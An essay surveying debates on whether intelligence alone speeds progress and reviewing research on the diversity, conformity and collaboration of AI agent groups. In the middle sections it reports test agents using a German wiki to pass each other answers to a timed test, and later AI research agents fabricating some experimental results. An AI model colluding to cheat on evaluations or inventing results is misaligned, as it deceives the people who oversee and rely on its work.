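In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His essay *Thinkism*, published on his blog The Technium, was a reply to people who expected a Singularity, a sudden burst of progress once machines become smarter than people. In one scenario he quotes, an AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines.

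Kelly thinks "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He accepts that AI will speed up science but rejects the idea that progress would be instant. By 2017 he was also making the broader argument that intelligence is only one factor in progress, which Boing Boing (2017) lists among five of his "heresies".

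In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the protein scenario more seriously. He wrote that if an AI could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular machines would probably follow very soon.

Events have since given each of them some support. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, so computation replaced a lot of slow experiments. But AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over five decades, and several years later nobody had built the machine-building machines. Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence, which AlphaFold isn't, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that solving the thinking part of a problem can still leave most of the other work to do.

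Yudkowsky also noticed that most laboratories close at night. He argues that if equipment limited progress, nobody would leave it idle while the researchers slept. Astronomers, for example, schedule every minute on a big telescope. The argument is clever but not very convincing for biology, because cells keep growing in an empty laboratory.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much being smarter would help with a particular task, since hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists other things that could run short, including data, time for experiments, and people's willingness to change laws and habits. He adds that some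 problems are too chaotic for anyone to predict and that nobody can break the laws of physics.

He expects these limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. For example, a smarter biologist might invent a cell test that replaces a slow animal test. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of this but predicts slower progress because of human imperfections and legal constraints.

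Amodei's boldest claim is that enough talented researchers could make biology's most important discoveries ten times as often. He mostly means new tools, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He also says the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.

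The long delay does show that people can overlook an important idea. But it was also due to missing evidence, because biologists first had to find out what CRISPR did. Only in 2007 did an experiment on bacteria used in yoghurt show that it protects them from viruses. And if the idea was overlooked because nobody happened to look, a larger number of ordinary researchers might have helped as much as a few brilliant ones.

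### Brains and culture

Kelly's objection about experiments would apply to a million AI systems as much as to one. A separate objection is that individual intelligence was never the main source of human power. Katja Grace makes this case in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where she asks whether AI could overpower humanity. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is better off because people between Alice's time and his shared and accumulated discoveries.

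Grace therefore argues against expecting an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, had gone further in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape" and that most human intelligence is in books, tools and other people. He argued that no individual person could build a superhuman AI, so no individual AI will be able to build one better than itself either. He expected civilisation to do it gradually. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in his reply, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

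Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of the world, but says this doesn't show it needs a lot. His counterexample is the board game Go. Generations of players had built up knowledge of the game that no one person could have reinvented. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules and surpassed all those players after playing against itself for three days.

AlphaGo Zero's success refutes any general claim that one system can't overtake a culture. It is weaker evidence about science, because a game of Go played inside a computer is a real game with a definite winner, so the program could get as much experience as it needed there. A biologist who simulates a cell still has to check the simulation against a real cell.

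Yudkowsky's other main argument is about evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks better "algorithms", or ways of thinking, account for most of the difference in ability. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful to our ancestors, their brains could have shrunk as they became more efficient, saving energy. Their brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been useful. Yudkowsky sees no sign in this history that improving a mind gets steadily less worthwhile.

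But extra brainpower may have been an advantage because there was more and more to learn from other people. Evans and colleagues point out that primates' intelligence increased with the size of their social groups rather than with the difficulty of their habitats. The growth of the brain would then also be evidence for the collective view.

Grace and Yudkowsky also make different comparisons. Grace compares Alice and Bob, who have the same kind of brain but different cultures, while Yudkowsky compares chimpanzees and modern humans, who differ in both.

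| | Little accumulated culture | Modern culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee brain | Twigs for catching termites | Some signs learned from human teachers |
| Human brain | Stone Age tools | Computers and Moon landings |

A human brain without much culture gets as far as Alice did, and a chimpanzee that grows up among people learns some signs but no algebra. Human brains and culture seem to need each other, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the Moon landings came from each.

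This still leaves open whether a better brain would bring another leap of the same size. Perhaps our ancestors gained so much because they became able to accumulate knowledge at all, which can happen only once. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously, but replies that people may be only slightly past that threshold, since they can't copy a whole skill from one head to another as machines might. He also asks why such large gains followed the printing press if speech had already brought most of the benefit. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern better communication, so they support the importance of interaction as well as intelligence.

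### More minds, faster minds or better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways for a system to be far more capable than a human mind. A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that achieve far more together than any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much smarter. The first adds thinking time, and the second adds minds and contact between them. Human history provides little evidence about the third, because no society has ever had members whose minds were as far above the rest as ours are above a chimpanzee's.

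The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject at length with Yudkowsky in late 2008, expected most of the change to come from a larger number of minds. He imagined an economy of "ems", or software copies of human brains, in which anyone with enough computers could have more skilled workers almost at once. He based his forecast on earlier jumps in growth, which he dated to the first animal brains, the first humans, farming and industry. He thought the next jump might lead to an economy that doubles every week to month. He distrusted theories about smarter minds because theories are easy to invent but hard to check against something unfamiliar.

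Yudkowsky objected that people choose whatever historical comparison seems obvious to them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the future with Moore's law, while a commenter compared the Singularity to prophecies of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate". Hanson had only four jumps as evidence, so it is hard to see how he could be sure of the next one.

Yudkowsky himself thought that adding minds was the worst way to use extra computing power, making them faster or larger was better, and improving how they think was best. If a computer is split into ten parts that can barely communicate, the parts can never do more than the whole and will often do less. Hanson answered that he had left speed and quality out of his model to keep it simple, not because he thought they were negligible.

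As evidence about people, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky concluded that thousands of brains joined only by speech and argument combine very inefficiently.

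Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, though, and Yudkowsky later added a note that this substantially weakens the evidence. He also acknowledged that the team played far better than its best individual members could have. So the game is decent evidence that a group can improve on its members, and some evidence that one exceptional player can still beat the group. A chess team must agree on a single move each time, whereas scientists can try many ideas at once.

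In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might speed up about fiftyfold. By Amdahl's law, that would mean only about 2% of research time is spent waiting for computers and everything else. This looks low, since most of the researchers Forethought interviewed named experiments as the main limit. But Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting.

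### A social intelligence explosion

Evans and colleagues think it is a mistake to argue about a single great mind. Their 2026 essay in *Science* describes language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier "intelligence explosions" that came from new ways of connecting minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't have to understand the economy he was helping to run. They expect the next explosion to involve billions of people and even more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results.

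They even find something social inside a single model. With other researchers, they studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the models' written reasoning reads like a conversation in which several people question, contradict and check each other. The researchers call this a "society of thought". Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but a model rewarded only for correct answers starts to do it more. The researchers also strengthened the conversational style to test whether it helps, and they conclude that it, and not just longer thinking, accounts for the models' better accuracy on hard problems.

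That is better evidence than a correlation, and it shows that the same amount of thinking can be more or less useful depending on its form. But all the voices come from the same model, so although one can catch another's mistake, none can supply the results of an experiment that the model has no information about. Similarly, an American biochemist who lost his German journals in 1914 could not have learned what was in them by arguing with himself.

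The finding also partly undermines the essay's conclusion. If one model can debate usefully with itself, then it can get from thinking time some of what people get from each other, and a single large system may need partners less than a person does.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply published in March 2026, the network scientist Petter Holme objects that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, citing the diminishing returns in academic science as an example. He suggests the two may now cancel out, in which case neither people nor the agents that learned from them would get much further. He doesn't claim to know this, and he would like both sides to stop arguing from analogies with human society.

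Holme's reply is a short blog post without measurements, and science may have slowed because the remaining problems are harder. But the experiments on networks support his basic point, since groups whose members were all in contact sometimes settled on a worse answer than divided groups.

Neither side can get its conclusion from history alone. As Grace herself says, the importance of interaction to people doesn't show that AI systems can't interact. Her best guess is that they will be better than people at coordinating and absorbing information. Even Yudkowsky's picture of a fast AI is social. He suggests imagining a high-speed civilisation shut in a box with slow internet access, which a believer in the collective brain could accept. Kelly would still question how that civilisation could run experiments.

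It is as big a leap to assume that AI systems will gain from contact what people gained. The machinists in a saloon worked for different firms and had seen different machines. Yudkowsky writes of thousands of telepathic Einsteins, who would avoid the copying losses in Henrich's model. But a population in that model also needs variety to improve, and telepathy doesn't provide any.

### What models inherit from people

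Unlike Alice, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Evans and colleagues call this "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". Even a model that never communicates with another has learned from the work of millions of people, much as Newton could build on Descartes and Wallis while alone in Lincolnshire. So Chollet's point about a human raised in the jungle is a poor guide to what one AI system could do.

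However, not all knowledge is written down. Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits and working with one another, and that a factory embodies knowledge its owner may be unable to put into words. When only three or four men in America could build and run a Bessemer steel plant, books alone could not have replaced them. Researchers also tend not to publish their failures, though accounts of failure were some of the most useful entries in the Cornish engine reports. AI systems don't automatically get this knowledge from text, but they could learn some of it by working in factories and laboratories.

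Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks humanity's rapid rise began when people became able to pass on what they learned. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only slow genetic change carries over. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

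Pope concludes that we should not expect AI to make a similar leap, because developers already put most of their computing power into learning and have no comparable waste to remove. The figure of 100,000 is very rough, since nobody knows how to compare an adjustment in a brain with a change in a gene. Young animals also learn by imitating their parents, but Pope's argument can still hold if imitation passes on about the same amount each time while human culture keeps growing.

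But AI systems do lose some of what they learn. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. If one copy works out something new during a task, other copies can't use the discovery unless someone saves it where they can find it or trains a later model on it. The animals in Pope's account lose what they learn in a similar way, so developers who fixed this problem well might see a larger jump than he expects.

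Pope allows that AI systems might still progress quickly in other ways, by speeding up AI research or seeking out the data they lack. His example is an AI that improves at bioengineering by running its own rapid cycle of biological experiments. It would get the new data that Kelly said thinking can't provide, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

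## Do many copies of an AI count as a large population?

A company with enough chips can run ten thousand copies of an AI agent at once. In Kremer's simplest model, every copy would be an extra inventor. But Henrich's model depends on differences between learners, and copies of the same AI may differ very little.

In other ways the copies have large advantages. Adding one more takes only computing power, while a new biologist takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Agents can copy a file perfectly, so Henrich's copying loss, α, is close to zero for anything that fits in a file. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) adds that trying an alternative approach can take people years but takes agents little time, and that agents with different methods don't have the personal friction that people do. The paper doesn't measure any of this, but it is hard to doubt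 that agents are fast.

The comparison between AI copies and a large population is weaker on memory and turnover. In June 2026, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a small German wiki and used it to pass each other questions and answers from a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) point out in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that whatever one group learned could reach the next only through the wiki's pages.

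Lack of variety may be the biggest problem. In Henrich's model, the best of N learners beats the average by β ln N, where β measures how much the learners vary. The best of ten thousand learners therefore leads by 9.2 if β is 1, but by only 0.92 if β is 0.1, which two or three learners with a β of 1 could match. Perfect copying would stop the less varied group from losing skills, but it would improve only a tenth as fast as the more varied group would with perfect copying.

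### Effective population

The effective population is the number of independent minds that would give the same variety as a larger group of similar ones. Survey statisticians have long used a formula for this, because ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from all over the country. If n minds each make an estimate, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the group's average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

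n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives n when the minds' errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 1 when they all make the same error (ρ = 1). Ten thousand agents with a ρ of 0.1 carry about as much independent information as ten. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10 here. The 0.1 is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate for any real group of agents.

The formula also applies to averages, but inventors seldom average their ideas. A group with a good verifier can discard everything except its best idea. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, correlation multiplies the best idea's lead over the average by √(1 − ρ), a much smaller penalty than the one for averages. The table shows how many independent minds would do as well as ten thousand correlated ones.

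| ρ | If the group averages its answers | If it keeps only the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | about 9,300 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 190 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | about 15 |

So a small correlation ruins a vote but does little harm to a search. The right-hand column is optimistic, though, because it is calculated as if every agent had some chance of having any given idea. If none of the copies can think of a particular idea, running more of them won't find it.

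Bertalanič and Fortuna (*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026) tested groups of up to thirty agents, mostly using small models, on exam questions. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing everyone else's. Measured by the variety of their answers, thirty agents counted as about 1.2 agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. When agents revised their arithmetic answers without seeing the others', thirty counted as about six.

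Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on which programs were relevant to cryptography. The estimated correlation between them (ρ) was 0.52, so the five counted as only about 1.6 independent models.

These figures make the groups look worse than they are, because agents also agree when they are right. By the same measure, thirty students who all know that 7 × 8 is 56 would count as one student. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between one model's answers to differences in question difficulty. For invention, the relevant measure is how similar agents' ideas are when there is no single right answer.

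### How similar AI ideas are

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas, and about 95% were duplicates. Someone reading them one at a time might not have noticed the repetition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with published work and still follow a handful of templates.

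That model is long out of date, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) found similar repetition across many models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

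Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two answers with different ideas would score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang's tests. Some of the sameness is real, but much less than the original scores suggest.

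Schaeffer and his co-authors also object that nobody had asked people to do the same tasks. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since ancient Greece.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids similarity scores by asking models for a single word. It gave 105 models, including some released that autumn, 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models named oak 95% of the time. When they could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

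Parikh compared the models with Americans who had answered similar questions about twenty years earlier, 31% of whom had named oak first. Across 14 categories, the models' answers were as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. The comparison is not exact, because the people listed as many examples as they could and Parikh counted only the first. But they were all American students, so a broader group would probably have varied even more.

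Reasoning seems to reduce this kind of variety. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. But a model that always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree might still produce varied ideas about chemistry.

There is some evidence that models are becoming more alike, but it is weaker than the evidence that they are already very similar. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 for original uses of everyday objects. The average distance (1 minus similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's requests, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. Parikh found no general trend when comparing models of similar size.

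The best counterexample uses a task from an earlier study, in which 73 teams of social scientists used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each twenty times. A human team tried about 16 statistical models on average, Codex 18 and Claude Code 53. The researchers conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods and Claude Code exceeded it.

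The number of statistical models is a poor measure of variety by itself, since an agent can produce fifty by changing one detail at a time. Codex also used the same basic estimation method in 95% of its runs. But the runs didn't all produce the same analysis. A model that gives the same one-word answer every time may still complete a task with hundreds of small decisions in many different ways.

### Conformity and copying

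Agents that start out different can become alike once they see each other's choices. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which De Marzo and other researchers gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

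Most of the ten models tested tended to choose whichever option was more popular, so small majorities could grow until everyone agreed. The equations that describe how atoms in a magnet line up also describe this process. Agreement became extremely unlikely above a certain group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group tested.

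More capable models generally kept larger groups in agreement, so better models may not solve the problem. But these are old models, and an agent had no reason to resist the majority because there was no right answer and nothing at stake. The experiment can't show whether an agent would abandon a good idea because the others preferred a bad one.

The agents on the German wiki had a real task, and the wiki kept a record of what each could have read before writing. De Marzo and his co-authors studied 1,201 usernames under which agents had written on pages about the test. Agents chose each page roughly in proportion to its share of the last 100 edits. They chose their names in the same way, so if a fifth of recent names contained "Scout", about a fifth of new ones did too. A model in which each newcomer copies parts of recent names, and invents a new part only 7% of the time, closely matches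 how often each part appeared.

This is a milder kind of copying than in the experiment. An agent that follows the majority makes a common option even more common, whereas one that copies each option in proportion to how common it is gives a rare option a fair chance of surviving. Human parents seem to copy in proportion too, since the same kind of model describes how baby names rise and fall in popularity. Agreeing on words also helped the agents understand each other's notes.

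The danger is that this kind of copying ignores quality. Agents were drawn to a page because it was recent, and the number of earlier visitors made little difference. De Marzo and his co-authors warn that whoever writes first can set a convention for everyone who arrives later. In a human group, some members would remember how things were done before, but here every agent was about an hour old. However, the study covers page choices, names and wording, where agents had little reason to be original.

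### When every scientist asks the same AI

Human scientists' ideas could also become less varied if they all take advice from one AI. The social scientists Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 of scientific monocultures, in which researchers believe they are exploring every possibility but explore only those that suit their AI tools.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a community of 100 scientists to find out when this would do harm. Each scientist's research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on nine others. In every round a scientist can copy a more successful neighbour, change one decision, or ask the AI, which can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. For those ten, the AI recommends the most successful scientist's current choices. Scientists accept advice only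 if it improves their results.

That advice can be wrong for the person asking. For example, a laboratory's way of analysing data may work well only because of how that laboratory collects its samples. In the simulation, the AI helped when scientists consulted it in moderation and the ten decisions it advised on were nearly independent of the other ten. When the two sets of decisions were closely linked, the AI made little difference at best, and frequent use lowered the community's final success.

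Some of the harm came from settling too early on a fairly good strategy, as in Lazer and Friedman's networks. The rest came from scientists wasting rounds on unsuitable advice instead of exploring for themselves. When members could each explore 15 of the 20 decisions, their communities gained quickly with the AI but often ended up worse off than without it. Communities whose members could explore only five kept a small gain.

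Variety during the search fell by 25% on average, but some of the largest falls came where the AI helped most, because scientists were converging on something good. The AI researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), who worked on ten known faults in AI models, may also have been converging on something good. On most of the faults they settled on one type of method partway through, but by then they had made about four fifths of their eventual progress.

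Fazelpour and his co-authors also tried two remedies. Recommending the choices of a random scientist from the top tenth helped only when the two halves were nearly independent. Recommending the best single change for each scientist helped in many more cases, and it preserved variety when used lightly. But that AI had complete information about each scientist's work and the exact effect of each change. The simulated scientists could also recognise bad advice at once, which real scientists often can't do, so a shared adviser could do more damage in practice than in the model.

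### Ways to add variety

Singer and Garzino Demo accept that monoculture is a real danger, but they blame it on relying on a single model. They suggest making agents differ through randomness in their answers, prompts that give them different perspectives, and different training data or designs. They don't think asking one model to criticise itself is enough. Drawing on human science and on models such as Zollman's, they make a good argument that variety would help, but they don't show how much variety each method adds.

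Prompts seem to add some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. Parikh found that asking for an unusual fruit instead of just a fruit raised the number of different answers from four to twelve, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

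Assigning AI agents expert roles can make their ideas less varied. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals. Agents playing junior researchers produced proposals as varied as about eight completely different ones, while the figure for agents playing experts from different fields was below five. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. Groups of seven agents produced only slightly more variety than groups of three.

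Using different model families looks more promising. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, mixing three families was the only change that raised the limit on a group's effective size. But those tests used questions with right answers, and on open-ended requests, models from different companies often give nearly the same response.

Developers can also train for variety. According to *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training a small model to be more original widened the range of its research proposals by about 1.4 categories out of seven. In the few open models whose training Parikh could follow step by step, answers moved closest to other models' answers when developers taught the model to respond like an assistant. At least some of the sameness therefore comes from how developers train models and could be avoided.

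Different histories may help even when the agents are copies of the same model. On the German wiki, agents mostly copied the page they were writing on, so the wording came to differ from page to page. A developer could create such differences by giving separate groups of agents different notes to read and different experiments to run. If ten thousand copies each ran a different experiment, they would have ten thousand different results to share, though they might all interpret their results in the same way.

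## What happens when AI agents do research together?

Researchers can measure what contact adds by running the same number of agents twice, once connected and once isolated. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 do something like this with fairly small groups. Studies of the largest groups have mostly lacked a comparison. If ten thousand agents prove a theorem in such a study, the result doesn't show that so many were needed or that communicating helped them.

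### Teams with a shared log

In September 2026, Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published one of the clearest comparisons, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things, and what they learn on one level helps with the next. Newer models find the games too easy, so the researchers ran 25 games with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model that nearly always fails at them.

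All the agents in a team ran the same model with the same instructions, and none was in charge. They shared a log that any agent could add to but none could erase. Each agent first claimed a numbered slot and announced an approach that no other agent had taken. It posted its findings as it worked, including failures, with enough evidence for the others to reproduce them. It was supposed to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one difference of its own.

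| | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Games finished by at least one isolated agent | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games finished by a connected team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Isolated agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |
| Tokens those isolated agents used, compared with the team | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |

The 13 and the 33 are less reliable than they look. The teams of five won 40 of their 500 attempts, all in just four games. In two of those games, exactly one of 64 isolated agents had won. A group of 33 drawn from the 64 would include that agent about half the time, so it would win those two games more often than the teams, which won only 15% and 20% of their attempts. The 33 would have dropped to about 26 if one more isolated agent had won either game, and risen to 64 if one of the two winners had failed.

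Luck can't explain the results on the game LP85, though. None of the 64 isolated agents finished it, while teams of five finished it 13 times out of 20.

Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves on LP85 and one other game, as many as a whole team had. Its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%, and it never finished the other game. This is a good test of whether an agent can make up for a lack of contact with others by making more moves, but not of whether it can do so by thinking more. Each move is a small experiment, and the rules already let agents reason as long as they like between moves.

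Teams of connected agents used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of isolated agents, and the isolated agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 tokens. When the researchers divided one agent's moves among five connected agents, the team did worse than the single agent because each member had too few moves to find anything worth sharing.

To explain why contact helps, the researchers use a simple model. Suppose a problem takes several steps and the agents can tell when a step is complete. Isolated agents each have to take every step, so the group finishes when its fastest member does. In a connected team, everyone moves on as soon as anyone completes a step. If Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs for step j, the two finishing times are

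isolated: minᵢ (Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ)

connected: Σⱼ (minᵢ Xᵢⱼ)

For example, suppose one agent needs 1, 5 and 3 hours for three steps, and another needs 4, 1 and 4. Each would take 9 hours alone, but if the faster agent does each step, the work takes 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 hours.

With only one step, the two formulas give the same answer, so contact doesn't help. It also helps little if the agents are so alike that they all get stuck in the same places. Their effective population is then smaller than their actual number, and five agents that search like two finish no sooner than two would.

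The researchers found roughly this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 jobs for an agent to do at a computer's command line. Agents often can't tell how good an unfinished solution is, because grading happens only at the end. A single agent succeeded 52.5% of the time. At least one of two isolated agents succeeded 62.4% of the time, and connected pairs succeeded 60.7% of the time. The comparison slightly favored the isolated pairs, because the researchers graded both of their answers, while a connected pair submitted only one. The researchers also did only a few runs, so this is weak evidence that contact did harm, but contact clearly didn't help much.

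Two longer tasks were closer to research. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and 0.894 for the previous record. According to the winning team's log, its agents built on each other's ideas, much as Cleveland's ironmasters did to improve their furnaces. One agent suggested putting each tile where it touched the most other tiles, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent, working from the description in the log without reading the first agent's code, wrote a version fast enough to search properly. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls.

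In the other task, four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had four days to write the smallest program that could read handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The connected team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human program and 3,160 for the best of four isolated agents. The gap is large, but it comes from one connected team.

### Sharing out a fixed amount of computing

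Each agent in the main games experiment had a full allowance of moves. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues instead gave a whole team the same amount of computing as one agent, so each member of a larger team had less. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents.

Teams did best in financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts of a question separately. There, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where every step depends on the one before, all the teams did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. This fits the earlier guess that seven mathematicians couldn't have done Wiles's proof in a year by each doing a seventh of it.

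Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was useful in the games experiment because it was bad at the games. Teams might matter less as models improve, but people also give better models harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues mainly studied office work, web searches, programming and planning, so their percentages may not carry over to research. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it usually identifies the best way to organise agents for a new task. Their findings don't really conflict with those of Park's group, whose teams also did badly when the whole team was limited to one agent's allowance.

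Anthropic ran a related comparison in which agents looked for security flaws in software. Park and colleagues report that the connected agents found more flaws than isolated ones but used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the connected agents may have found more because they searched more.

### Building on earlier results

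In the wheel experiment, people improved a wheel by starting from the previous person's attempts. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, tried something similar with AI "laboratories", groups of agents that read papers, ran experiments and wrote up the results. Each laboratory looked for better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 maths problems. At the start, the model got 70.2% right.

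A laboratory that read five of its own earlier papers before writing each new one reached 78.2% after 40 papers. When it didn't read them, it stopped improving at about 73.8%. The difference of about 22 problems is probably more than chance, and it suggests that keeping a record helps even when only one group is working.

The case for several laboratories is weaker. Three laboratories that read each other's papers averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4% for three that worked alone, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500. The best of the connected laboratories reached 79.8%, but the three together spent $280, compared with $92 for a single laboratory. They also sometimes repeated each other's experiments. The agents made up some of their results, so people had to check the code before reporting a score. These were early 2025 models, and newer ones might make better use of shared papers.

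*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of nine agents with a single agent that ran the same number of experiments. All nine agents used the same model, but three planned experiments and six ran them. They kept a shared record of results and dead ends, criticised each other's proposals before running them, and regrouped when progress stopped.

On one task, the agents adjusted the training of a small language model to make it predict text better. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took the single agent 65. The researchers then started both from a version the team had already improved, with the same list of dead ends. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings already close to their best values and never tried the change that gave the team its first success.

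The team's advantage seems to come from a wider search, though some of it could come from thinking harder about each experiment. Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments but not the number of tokens, and the team used more tokens. A single agent that used as many tokens to choose its next step might have done better too.

The researchers also removed parts of the team's organisation to find out which ones mattered.

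| Task | Full team | Shared record, no comments | Fully isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting signals between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
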